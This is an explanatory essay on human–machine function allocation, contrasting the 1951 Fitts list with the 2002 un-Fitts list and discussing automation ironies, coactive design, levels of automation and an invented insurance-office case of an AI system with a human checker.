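# The un-Fitts list: human–machine interdependence instead of task division

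## The 1951 Fitts list and the 2002 un-Fitts list

Function allocation is the step in engineering design where designers decide which of a system's functions people will perform and which machines will perform. Airliner autopilots and supermarket self-checkouts both result from such decisions. Engineers have often started from the Fitts list, which a group of American psychologists drew up in 1951. It contains six things that people do better than machines and five that machines do better than people. In 2002 another group of researchers published an alternative they called an "un-Fitts list", a table of what machines need people to do for them and what people create machines to do.

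### The air traffic control report

The older list is named after Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) set out a long-range programme of research on the human side of air traffic control. Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that was planning new equipment for the airways, paid for the study so that research on pilots and controllers could run alongside the engineering.

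Before they could recommend any research, the ten had to guess what people would be doing in the traffic control of the future. They saw four possibilities. The system might be fully automatic, or automatic with people watching over it. It might be semi-automatic, with people performing certain critical functions. Or people might stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. To choose among these, the psychologists wanted some general answer to the question of what people do better than machines and the reverse. This is the answer they gave, in slightly shortened form:

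| Humans appear to surpass present-day machines in the ability to | Present-day machines appear to surpass humans in the ability to |
|---|---|
| Detect small amounts of light or sound | Respond quickly to control signals, and apply great force with smoothness and precision |
| Perceive patterns of light or sound | Perform repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvise and use flexible procedures | Store information briefly and then erase it completely |
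| Store very large amounts of information for long periods, and recall what is relevant when it matters | Reason deductively, which includes computing |
| Reason inductively | Handle highly complex operations, meaning many different things at once |
| Exercise judgment | |

Most of the items rest on everyday examples. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. A driver can recognise his own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, which no instrument of the time could match. Their example of inductive reasoning, which forms a new principle from many observations, was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. To show where machines do better, they cited an experiment in which blindfolded, disoriented pilots were suddenly shown their instruments and had to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average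 of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. In discussing how well people do many things at once, they described a person working at full intellectual capacity as "essentially a one-channel computer".

The psychologists hedged all of this. Both column headings include the words "appear to" and "present-day", and the psychologists added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might one day build. They admitted that some of their statements about human capacity were little better than informed opinion. They made comparing human and machine abilities the first objective of their proposed research, which suggests they considered the question unsettled. They also doubted that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down.

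Later engineers mostly remembered the list. It became known as MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname that de Winter and Dodou traced to 1970 in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). They explained that the list, taken literally, amounts to a rule that engineers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Critics have attacked that rule for decades, but de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a sound approximation.

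### Where the un-Fitts list came from

The 2002 table belongs to human-centred computing, an approach whose advocates start from the work people are trying to do and treat the person and the machine as one system when designing. They set out much of it in short essays in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In one of these, *The triples rule*, Hoffman, Hayes and colleagues (2002) argued that designers should analyse the person, machine and context together, as a triple. The Fitts list covers the person and the machine but not the context. Under the triples rule, a drug pump on a quiet ward and the same pump in a moving ambulance are two design problems, even if the same nurse operates both. The essay therefore calls for engineers of complex systems to have a detailed study of the work itself.

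Another principle is named after Aretha Franklin, the singer of "Respect". It begins, "Do not devalue the human in order to justify the machine." Nor should designers criticize the machine to justify the human. They should argue for a combined system that amplifies both. A list that compares humans and machines task by task invites both faults, because each line ranks one below the other.

*A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) contains the un-Fitts list, but its main aim was to bring order to the "acronym soup" of names that researchers had coined for new ways of designing complex systems of people and technology. Hoffman and colleagues sorted the names into genera and varieties, as a botanist sorts roses, with human-centred computing as one genus.

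Sources disagree about who wrote the 2002 un-Fitts list. The index record for the July/August 2002 issue lists four authors: Robert Hoffman, Paul Feltovich, Kenneth Ford and David Woods. De Winter and Dodou cite six, adding Gary Klein and A. Feltovich. The longer list is probably right, because it is easy to leave names out of an index and De Winter and Dodou are unlikely to have invented two authors.

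The table's content comes from Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studied how new technology changes people's work. In the same year, in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) condensed such studies into four families of "laws" about adaptation, models, collaboration and responsibility. He added a fifth element, Norbert's Contrast, which he named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener and drew from Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. According to this contrast, machines are "literal minded" and cut off from the world around them, whereas people respond to context and stand to gain or lose by what happens.

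Literal-mindedness here means that a machine does what its program specifies, whether or not that still suits the situation. Woods wrote that people and computers start at these two poles and tend to slide back to them unless someone outside the system keeps putting in effort. That remark helps in reading the table, where three of the four things that machines need from people begin with "keep".

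### The table and what its entries mean

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson later reproduced the un-Fitts list in a handbook chapter, "Human-Agent Interaction". With its two halves side by side and the last row slightly shortened, it runs:

| Machines are constrained in that | Machines need people to | People are not limited in that | Yet they create machines to |
|---|---|---|---|
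| Sensitivity to context is low and is ontology-limited | Keep them aligned to the context | Sensitivity to context is high and is knowledge- and attention-driven | Help them stay informed of ongoing events |
| Sensitivity to change is low and recognition of anomaly is ontology-limited | Keep them stable given the variability and change inherent in the world | Sensitivity to change is high and is driven by the recognition of anomaly | Help them align and repair their perceptions because they rely on mediated stimuli |
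| Adaptability to change is low and is ontology-limited | Repair their ontologies | Adaptability to change is high and is goal-driven | Effect positive change following situation change |
| They are not "aware" that the model of the world is itself in the world | Keep the model aligned with the world | They are aware that the model of the world is itself in the world | Computationally instantiate their models of the world |

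An "ontology-limited" machine can only take account of things that fit its ontology, which in computing means the set of categories it uses to represent the world. A car's navigation system, for example, has categories for roads, junctions, speed limits and travel times, but not for a child who gets carsick on bends. It therefore recommends the winding road over the hill because that route is four minutes faster. The driver, who knows about the child, takes the motorway instead, and so keeps the machine aligned to the context. A programmer could add a setting for carsick passengers, but the system would still miss other things nobody had thought to include.

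The second machine entry concerns change, especially change that ought to make someone suspicious. If somebody leaves a window open in January, the thermostat registers a cold room and runs the boiler without a break. This is normal operation for the thermostat, because the temperature is below the setting and the heating is on. A person who feels the draught shuts the window and the heating goes back to normal, which is an example of people keeping a machine stable in a variable world.

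Sometimes a single correction is not enough because the machine's categories no longer fit. Suppose a hardware shop's stock program records every item as in stock, sold or returned, and the shop starts lending out tools. Staff enter each loan as a sale and a later return, which distorts the sales figures, until somebody adds a category for items on loan. That person has repaired the machine's ontology, or set of categories, which is the third entry in the column.

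The fourth entry concerns the fact that a model of the world, such as a map, a timetable or a forecast, is also part of the world. Somebody made it on a certain date, it can be wrong, and people who act on it may change what it describes. For example, a traffic app that shows a side street as clear may send several hundred drivers down it and cause a jam. Programmers can build in an estimate of that effect, but the enlarged model can also be wrong or out of date, so someone still has to check it against the street.

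The human half of the table starts with people's strengths, then uses the word "yet" to introduce the reasons they still build machines. People's sensitivity to context depends on what they know and what they are attending to, and they can attend only to what is within range. A father can tell a hungry cry from a frightened one only if he hears it, so he puts a baby monitor in the bedroom before he goes downstairs.

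"Mediated stimuli" are things people perceive through an instrument rather than directly. For example, a baker notices at once that her loaves are browning too early, but she knows the oven's heat only from a dial, which may be wrong. She buys a separate thermometer, finds that the oven runs twenty degrees hot, and reads the dial differently from then on. She noticed the anomaly herself, and the second instrument let her correct her perception of the heat.

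People also change what they do when their situation changes, and their goals guide how they adapt. When a cellar floods, a family gives up on saving the carpet and decides to save the boiler. They then need a pump to remove the water, which is a machine created to "effect positive change". Last, a couple thinking about a mortgage have a rough model of their future income and spending, and they know it is a guess. They "computationally instantiate" the model, or turn it into something a computer can run, when they put it in a spreadsheet to see what happens if interest rates rise by two points.

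### Two performers, or two suppliers

A designer can use each item on the 1951 Fitts list to see whether a person or a machine performs a task better. Counting stock is repetitive and routine, so the hardware shop is right to give it to a machine. But the list doesn't cover the work of adding a category for lent tools to the stock program. That job exists because the shop has the program, so it wasn't among the tasks to divide at the start.

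Nearly every entry in the second and fourth columns of the un-Fitts list is a job that one party does for the other. When one party has a weakness, the other has a duty to help with it, whereas under the Fitts list that party would take over the task. For example, the machine continues to count while a person keeps its categories in order, and the person continues to judge the bread while the thermometer corrects the information she relies on.

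The un-Fitts list departs from the 1951 list less than its name suggests. Its first and third columns still compare people with machines, using the words "low" and "high", and people come out ahead in every row. The strengths that Fitts and his colleagues credited to machines, such as speed, force and tireless repetition, appear only indirectly, in the purposes for which people build machines. The first column describes the machines of 2002, much as the Fitts list described those of 1951, so a designer has to check each limit against the machine at hand. The table applies only once a person and a machine are going to work together, so a shop can't use it to decide whether to buy a stock program. Even after that decision, somebody has to work out, for that shop and that program, who will notice when the categories no longer fit.

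## Dividing work by comparing abilities, and where it fails

To use the Fitts list as a design method, a designer lists every function the system has to perform and assigns each one to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. According to HFES, the American professional society for human factors, engineering psychologists usually find these functions by working backward from the system's goal to the conditions that must hold for people to reach it. They then predict whether automation or a person would meet each condition more reliably and cheaply. The Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation* broadens the comparison to include fatigue, hazards, ethical issues and whether people want to do the job at all.

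Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, describe a fuller version that their firm was developing for nuclear power plant control rooms. The design team first assigns the functions that leave no real choice. A function must go to a machine if conditions would harm a person, the response has to be faster than human reactions, or regulations require automation. It must go to a person if the task is to devise a strategy or decide what an event means. The team then allocates the rest, usually a substantial part of the system, function by function on a best-choice basis. Finally, it tests whether people can do their assigned tasks and whether anyone would accept the job those tasks add up to. If either test fails, the team allocates again.

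Designers seem to use the full procedure less often than its fame suggests. Price and Pulliam's firm had studied recent military projects for the US Department of Defense, whose rules required designers to allocate functions. It found no project in which they had done so systematically for the whole system. Yet de Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the Fitts list, or a variant of it, more than any other technique. Most of them probably used it informally, to think about one function at a time.

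### An invented insurance office

Suppose an insurance office handles 100 claims a day. A clerk decides the claims and gets 4 wrong. The manager tries an AI system on the same claims and it gets 3 wrong, so by the rule the AI system gets the job. The manager keeps one person to check its decisions, who catches a third of the errors and leaves 2 a day. That is half the clerk's number, so the change is an improvement as long as the claims stay the same.

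Then the company redesigns its claim form, and the AI system starts getting 20 claims in 100 wrong. The checker still catches a third of the errors, so about 13 get through. To match the clerk's 4 errors, the checker would have to catch 16 of the 20. Since the checker misses two-thirds of the errors, and two-thirds of 6 is 4, the arrangement is worse than the clerk once the AI system's error rate passes 6%.

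This assumes that the clerk would have gone on making 4 errors, although a new form might confuse her too. The result also depends on how long the trouble lasts. With the AI system, the office avoids 2 errors on each ordinary day and suffers about 9 extra on each bad one, so it has fewer errors over a year unless more than about 18 days in every 100 are bad. If somebody spots the problem on the first morning, the office suffers few extra errors, but if that takes three months, it ends the year with more errors than the clerk would have made.

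The manager compared the clerk and the AI system on one function, deciding claims, and on one version of the form. The list of functions left out noticing that a form has changed, because the clerk had always done this without anyone naming it. It also left out checking the AI system's decisions, because that was a new job created by the machine, like the hardware shop's work on its stock categories.

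### How automation changes the person's job

Critics call the manager's mistake the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work as it was. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that asking "who does what" cannot improve coordination between people and automation, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker later wrote, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody anticipated.

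Automation can introduce new weaknesses, such as losing track of which mode a system is in. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) quotes the accident report on Asiana flight 214, which hit the seawall at San Francisco airport in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but chose an autopilot mode that began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three crew members watching the approach noticed the switch, and the aircraft became too low and too slow. Crews can miss such a switch only in an aircraft with an autothrottle. One crash can't show whether autothrottles cause more accidents than they prevent, but a designer who only compared how well pilots and autothrottles hold a speed would not have foreseen this weakness.

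New work can also be mundane. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to reconfigure the display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although technicians had to set it up again each time.

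Early signs of something similar have appeared with generative AI. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed more than 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, along with 62 Reddit posts and their comments. Most of the designers expected AI to relieve them of repetitive work, but one objected that verifying the output cancelled the time saved. The study collected opinions and did not measure anyone's time or skill.

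The fullest account of what happens to the person comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Usually the operator must still watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

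Taking over control requires skills that fade without practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, a practised operator may have become inexperienced. An operator who has to take over in an emergency also has no time to get a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. Taking over also requires more skill than normal, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

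Operators also have difficulty monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers can add alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The most serious problem is that designers often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it isn't obvious whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

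The half-hour limit applies only loosely to the insurance checker, who reads a claim every few minutes. The loss of skill is a more serious worry. A checker who used to be the clerk catches errors with knowledge she gained by deciding claims herself, but her successor may never have decided one. Bainbridge described the same worry about automated plants, which relied on the skills of former manual operators. If the share of errors caught fell from a third to a tenth, the AI system, even with a checker, would do worse than the original clerk once its error rate exceeded only about 4.4%.

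Bainbridge suggested letting operators of automated systems control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She noted that such practice costs money, and that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most practice because they so rarely have to step in.

### Can people and machines be compared at all?

Jordan raised a more basic objection in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963. He accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct, but he rejected the comparison between people and machines. It requires a designer to describe what a person does in terms that also fit a machine, and once engineers can describe a function that exactly, they can generally build something that performs it better. Jordan concluded that insofar as a man becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more".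 He preferred to treat the two as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

Fitts saw the same difficulty. In 1962 he wrote that if we can't build a machine to match a person at some function, this shows how little psychologists understand about that function. De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious, because the 1951 list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Their reply is weaker now because machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the article.

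Still, Jordan's argument proves less than it seems to, because two things can complement each other in some respects and be comparable in others. The insurance manager did compare a clerk with an AI system, and both error rates were correct. But the comparison did not show how well a person and the system would perform together, which the office needed to know.

Hollnagel and Dekker blame the standard of comparison, which they say has always been set "on technological premises" and so has rarely favoured humans. A machine can handle only the kinds of input its designers have defined, so the designers need users to respond in expected ways and end up describing them as machines too. By that standard, any variation in how people work looks like a fault. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems depend on this variation, because real work always differs from what the designers imagined. A clerk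 who telephones a claimant because something looks odd is slower and less uniform than the AI system, so she does worse on the manager's figures, but the same habit might have led her to ask about the new form.

Hollnagel and Dekker's history is less convincing. They attribute to Fitts the complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", as if he wanted to bring people up to the standard of machines. The sentence comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook, which the psychologist Morris Viteles quoted in his foreword to the 1951 report. Viteles then endorsed the opposite principle, that engineers should make machines to suit people. The list also credits humans with improvisation and judgment, which nobody would choose as criteria to make machines look better. The bias Hollnagel and Dekker describe is real, but it probably comes more from what managers find easy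 to count than from the list.

### The case for the Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, and think people should judge it by how well it explains the allocations designers have already made. It does well on that test, since engineers in aviation, robotics and driving have mostly automated the routine, repetitive tasks and left diagnosis and planning to people, as the list would predict. The list is also simple. Researchers have proposed many more detailed models, but these tend to cover only a narrow area. One calculates how long a car's computer should wait between messages to the driver, given the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road.

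De Winter and Dodou also have a good objection to the critics. Theories about how people and machines complement each other don't help anyone decide whether to automate a given function, and it is hard to think of a result that would prove them wrong. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask "How do we make them get along together?", but that question doesn't help an engineer who has to decide whether a valve will have a motor or a handle. De Winter and Dodou quote Lintern, another researcher in the field, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation.

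But a theory that predicts what engineers automate doesn't show that they were right to automate it. The insurance manager behaved just as the theory predicts. And if the Fitts list is the technique practitioners use most, it may predict their decisions partly because they followed it.

De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they say that critics have overlooked the rest of the 1951 report. Fitts and his colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. They wrote that a person can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before. These two points make up much of the argument Bainbridge published 32 years later. Fitts and his colleagues also proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people. Railways already worked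 this way, with staff moving the trains and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In the insurance office, the clerk would decide the claims and the AI system would look for her mistakes.

However, these warnings are in the pages around the list, and de Winter and Dodou concede that the list itself doesn't include them, so an engineer who had only the table would have missed them. In 1962 Fitts said he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

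Some of the list's entries are also out of date. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online from 103 countries about its eleven statements. The respondents thought that machines had surpassed humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that the 1951 list credits to people. The survey recorded beliefs rather than performance, and it is more than a decade old. A designer can correct outdated entries, but even the manager's up-to-date figures did not show what would happen when the form changed.

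### When a plain comparison is good enough

Hollnagel and Dekker accept that one part can replace another when the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably. Adding up the insurance office's daily payments nearly meets those conditions. The arithmetic stays the same when the form changes, nobody has to stand ready to do the sums by hand, and a wrong total shows up when the accountant compares it with the bank statement. The manager can safely give that job to a person or a machine, whichever is faster and cheaper.

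The obvious cases in Price and Pulliam's procedure need little further thought. If a reactor fault develops within seconds, no operator could take over in time, so Bainbridge held that the response must be automatic and reliable. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she advised letting the machine shut itself down. The insurance office could likewise stop the AI system whenever the form changed and send the claims to a clerk, provided it still employed one and somebody told her about the new form.

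## Working out what human and machine need from each other

A designer who reads the un-Fitts list learns that somebody has to keep a machine aligned to its context, but not who should do it, when, or with what information. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who reproduced the list in their handbook chapter, also helped develop a procedure for answering those questions, called coactive design. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for people who work with robots, but it applies equally well to software.

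### Joint activity

Coactive design is meant for joint activity, in which the parties aim at a common product and must coordinate to reach it. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose ideas the method builds on, contrasted a musical solo with a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in the duet she also has to follow the other player and be easy to follow. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues argued in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) that such work depends on the parties being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions.

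The agreement to work together is usually tacit. Klein, Woods and colleagues pointed out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners therefore rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. A colleague puts his coat on before going home, for example, but a program that has stopped updating may leave the same figures on the screen as one that is working.

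Johnson and colleagues use "capacity" to mean everything a party needs to do an activity competently on its own, including resources such as time and battery charge. A party that lacks some of this capacity has a hard dependence on help. For example, a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs somebody else to help with a heavier box. A party has a soft dependence when it could manage alone but would do better with help, as when one person tells another that it has started to rain.

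They suspect that handling soft dependences well is what separates great teams from good ones. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer some support for this in *RT4T*. They had twelve people play a computer game in teams of two to eight, fetching coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivering them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in. They could have finished without telling each other where the blocks were or what they had just picked up, yet such updates typically made up about 60% of their communication. The share rose when the required order was more complex. The experimenters did not report whether teams that exchanged more updates finished sooner.

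Help can also create new needs. A blind person with a guide dog gets around obstacles more easily but now has to direct the dog.

To support any of this help, a designer has to provide three things. Observability means each party can see what matters about the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can change what the other does, by a command or just a warning. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked for observability and directability, and counted seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Coactive design doesn't try to maximise any of the three, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

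### Interdependence analysis

The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, breaking the task into steps and writing beside each one the capacities it requires, such as sensing something or interpreting it. Then she lists the possible arrangements, with one party performing the step and the others helping, and swaps the roles to get alternatives. In each arrangement she rates the parties with four colours, which have different meanings for performers and helpers:

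| Colour | Party performing the step | Party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the step fails |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

If a helper's rating is orange, the designer has to build in support. If it is yellow or green, she can choose whether to include it. If it is red, the performer works without help, so engineers have to make it reliable.

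One worked example is a robot that Terrence Fong built in 2001. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, so its rating for interpreting obstacles is yellow. A person could judge this better, so the helper's rating is yellow too. If the designer wants that help, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask reliably before it proceeds (predictability). Fong met these requirements by having the robot send a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

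After choosing a mechanism, the designer must go through the table again, because the mechanism may have changed what the parties need elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues had to do this in 2013, when they entered a virtual robotics competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An operator had to guide a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as picking up a hose and attaching it to a tap. The organisers delayed the signals by at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot balance, and the team worked hard to make it walk reliably. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so the team didn't automate it. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand, but neither could do it every time, so the team supported both ways of doing it.

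The team then tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. Playing the sequence one step at a time didn't solve the problem, because a bad grasp still meant starting over. In the version that worked, the operator could see the next movement and change, repeat or skip it. The team ran 50 such scripts in the hose task and intervened in half of them. Eight still failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

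The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60 against 39 for the runner-up. The result doesn't show how much the method contributed, since the teams must have differed in programming and operating skill as well. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same devices without the method. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and only 1% by setting the joints individually. A designer who went by how often people used each control would have removed the joint controls, but without them three of the five hose runs would have failed.

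### The insurance office's table

For three steps in the invented insurance office, the manager's table might look like this:

| Step | Capacity required | AI system performing | Person helping | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim on the usual form | Knowledge of the policy and the ability to weigh evidence | Yellow: gets 3 in 100 wrong | Yellow: catches a third of the errors | The checker sees the claim and the grounds for the decision, and can change it before the customer hears |
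| Notice that the form has changed | Knowledge of the old form, or advance warning | Red: has no category for a new form | Orange: nobody else will notice | The checker sees the original form, knows when changes are due, and can stop the system |
| Decide claims on the new form | Knowledge of what each new field means | Orange: gets 20 in 100 wrong | Orange: somebody has to correct the system's reading of the form | The system holds these claims for a clerk until somebody has corrected and retested it |

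The manager's original comparison covered only the first row. The second row shows that the design of the checker's screen matters. If the screen displays only the AI system's summary of each claim, she may never see the new form, however alert she is. The department that redesigns the form also has to warn her, although it doesn't handle claims and probably wouldn't appear in a comparison of clerks with AI systems.

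People can also notice the change without recognising the new form. The checker corrects about 1 error on an ordinary day and about 7 on a day with the new form. If errors occur at random, 7 or more corrections would occur on only about one ordinary day in 12,000, so anyone who counts them will see the problem on the first day. A less skilled checker, who caught only a tenth of the errors, would make about 2 corrections on the bad day. This would be a much weaker warning, because 2 or more would also occur on one ordinary day in 27. Counting corrections is also a new job, like directing the guide dog, and somebody has to check the number each afternoon and have the authority to stop the system.

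For the last row, the manager should also try swapping the roles so that a clerk decides the claims. The clerk might make more than her usual 4 errors a day, but probably fewer than the 13 that now get past the checker.

Like function allocation, interdependence analysis starts from a list of steps, so it can miss a step that isn't on the list. The manager's list left out noticing a new form, and no colour rating would have added it. The un-Fitts list can help if the designer turns its second column into questions and asks them about every step, such as who will notice when the context changes and who will repair the machine's categories. For the step "decide a claim", asking about categories quickly leads the designer to the form, because the AI system's categories match the form's fields.

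### Levels of automation

In a more familiar approach, the manager would choose how much autonomy to give the AI system. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled underwater robots, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

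Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, rejected levels of automation as a basis for design. They doubted, for example, that the levels run from less autonomy to more. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few and a person chooses among them. Even at this seemingly modest level, the computer may already have made the important decision if she can't see which options it removed. "Autonomy" can also mean either being able to do the work unaided or being free to act without permission. An insurance system that decides every claim but pays nothing until a clerk agrees can do the work unaided but can't act without permission, and a middle level wouldn't show either fact.

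Sheridan and Verplank had meant the levels for "a single elemental decisive step", but later engineers applied them to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues object mainly that a level doesn't help a designer foresee what a change will do. If the manager moves the insurance system from level 5 to level 7, where it acts first and informs the person afterwards, the interdependence table shows that the checker can no longer correct a decision before the customer hears it. A US Defense Science Board task force also found the levels unhelpful. According to Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, the task force advised the Department of Defense to abandon the debate over how to define them.

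David Kaber, a human factors researcher, has defended levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report that he admits the research findings conflict, but finds the levels handy and wants to keep them until researchers can give designers something better. He also points out that SAE, an engineering standards body, has adopted levels for automated driving.

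Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent years running simulator studies of complex process control, reply that most of the evidence comes from the wrong kind of work. They accept that a meta-analysis of 18 studies supports using levels of automation to predict performance in simple tasks. But only four of the studies included anyone other than students. Routine performance correlated positively with the degree of automation in one of those four, negatively in another and not at all in the remaining two. They also cite airlines that gave up rigid definitions of levels because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't form a simple hierarchy.

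Kaber is right that the alternatives are unproven. Far more experiments have tested levels of automation than coactive design, and Jamieson and Skraaning warn against treating teamwork as the only thing that matters. Levels are a convenient shorthand for a car buyer who wants to know whether she has to watch the road, but the insurance manager can't use them to work out who will notice the new form.

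### Testing the pair

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) used the block-fetching game to test what happens when a machine partner gains autonomy and nothing else changes. Each of 24 students in Delft played with a software partner at four degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, the player ordered every movement. At the second, one command covered several movements, and at the third, the partner could also choose which rooms to search for a colour. At the highest, it did the whole task itself, including choosing which block to fetch. The experimenters programmed the partner never to make a mistake, but it reported only that it had completed a task, not where it had seen other blocks.

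As autonomy rose, players found the partner less demanding to manage but harder to follow, in that they were less sure what it was doing or would do next. Both trends were statistically significant. At the highest degree of autonomy, the two partners wasted more time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the software got in the player's way at doors far more often. Five of the ten blocks that went astray were in this condition. When the experimenters asked which team had performed best, 63% of players chose the third degree of autonomy and 17% chose the highest.

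The evidence on speed is weaker. Average completion times improved as autonomy increased, then got worse at the highest level, but the differences were not significant. Johnson and colleagues note that 83% of players were not at their fastest with the most autonomous partner, but with four conditions, chance alone would produce 75%. The experiment shows that a partner that makes no errors can still coordinate badly. The experimenters did not test an equally autonomous partner that shared what it knew, so the results can't show that designing for interdependence solves the problem.

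Much more evidence exists on people who work with AI advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, the person and AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse on tasks where people made decisions and better on tasks where they created content. They also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so the effect sizes are out of date. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI makes it harder for a person to add anything.

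The insurance office fits the unfavourable pattern, because its task is to make decisions and its AI system is slightly better than the clerk. The earlier arithmetic assumed that the checker only corrects errors. If she also overturns 1 in 100 of the AI system's 97 correct decisions, she adds about one error a day, which cancels the one she removes. If she overturns 2 in 100, the office is back to the clerk's 4 errors.

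Explaining the AI's answers and displaying its confidence made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. This is a reason to doubt that adding more to the screen will achieve observability. But most of the experiments simply gave a person AI advice, so they provide little evidence about systems whose designers had worked out what each party needed.

In 2025 a team at Ohio State University published a test of AI tools for recognising patients on the verge of an emergency. The team included Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, whose findings the un-Fitts list draws on. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten historical cases with different combinations of AI predictions and explanations. With every version of the tool, participants did better when the AI was most correct and worse when it was most misleading. The study did not compare these tools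 with one designed through interdependence analysis. It does show why an average can mislead, since a hospital that tested only cases the AI handled well would have seen only the benefit. The researchers recommend measuring how people and AI perform together on cases the AI handles well, moderately well and badly.

The insurance manager could do this by giving the checker and the AI system one batch of claims on the usual form and another on a mocked-up new form, without telling the checker which is which. He should count the errors left at the end, the correct decisions she overturned, and the claims that went through before she stopped the system. A clerk should decide the same batches alone, for comparison.

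## Setting up human oversight of an AI system

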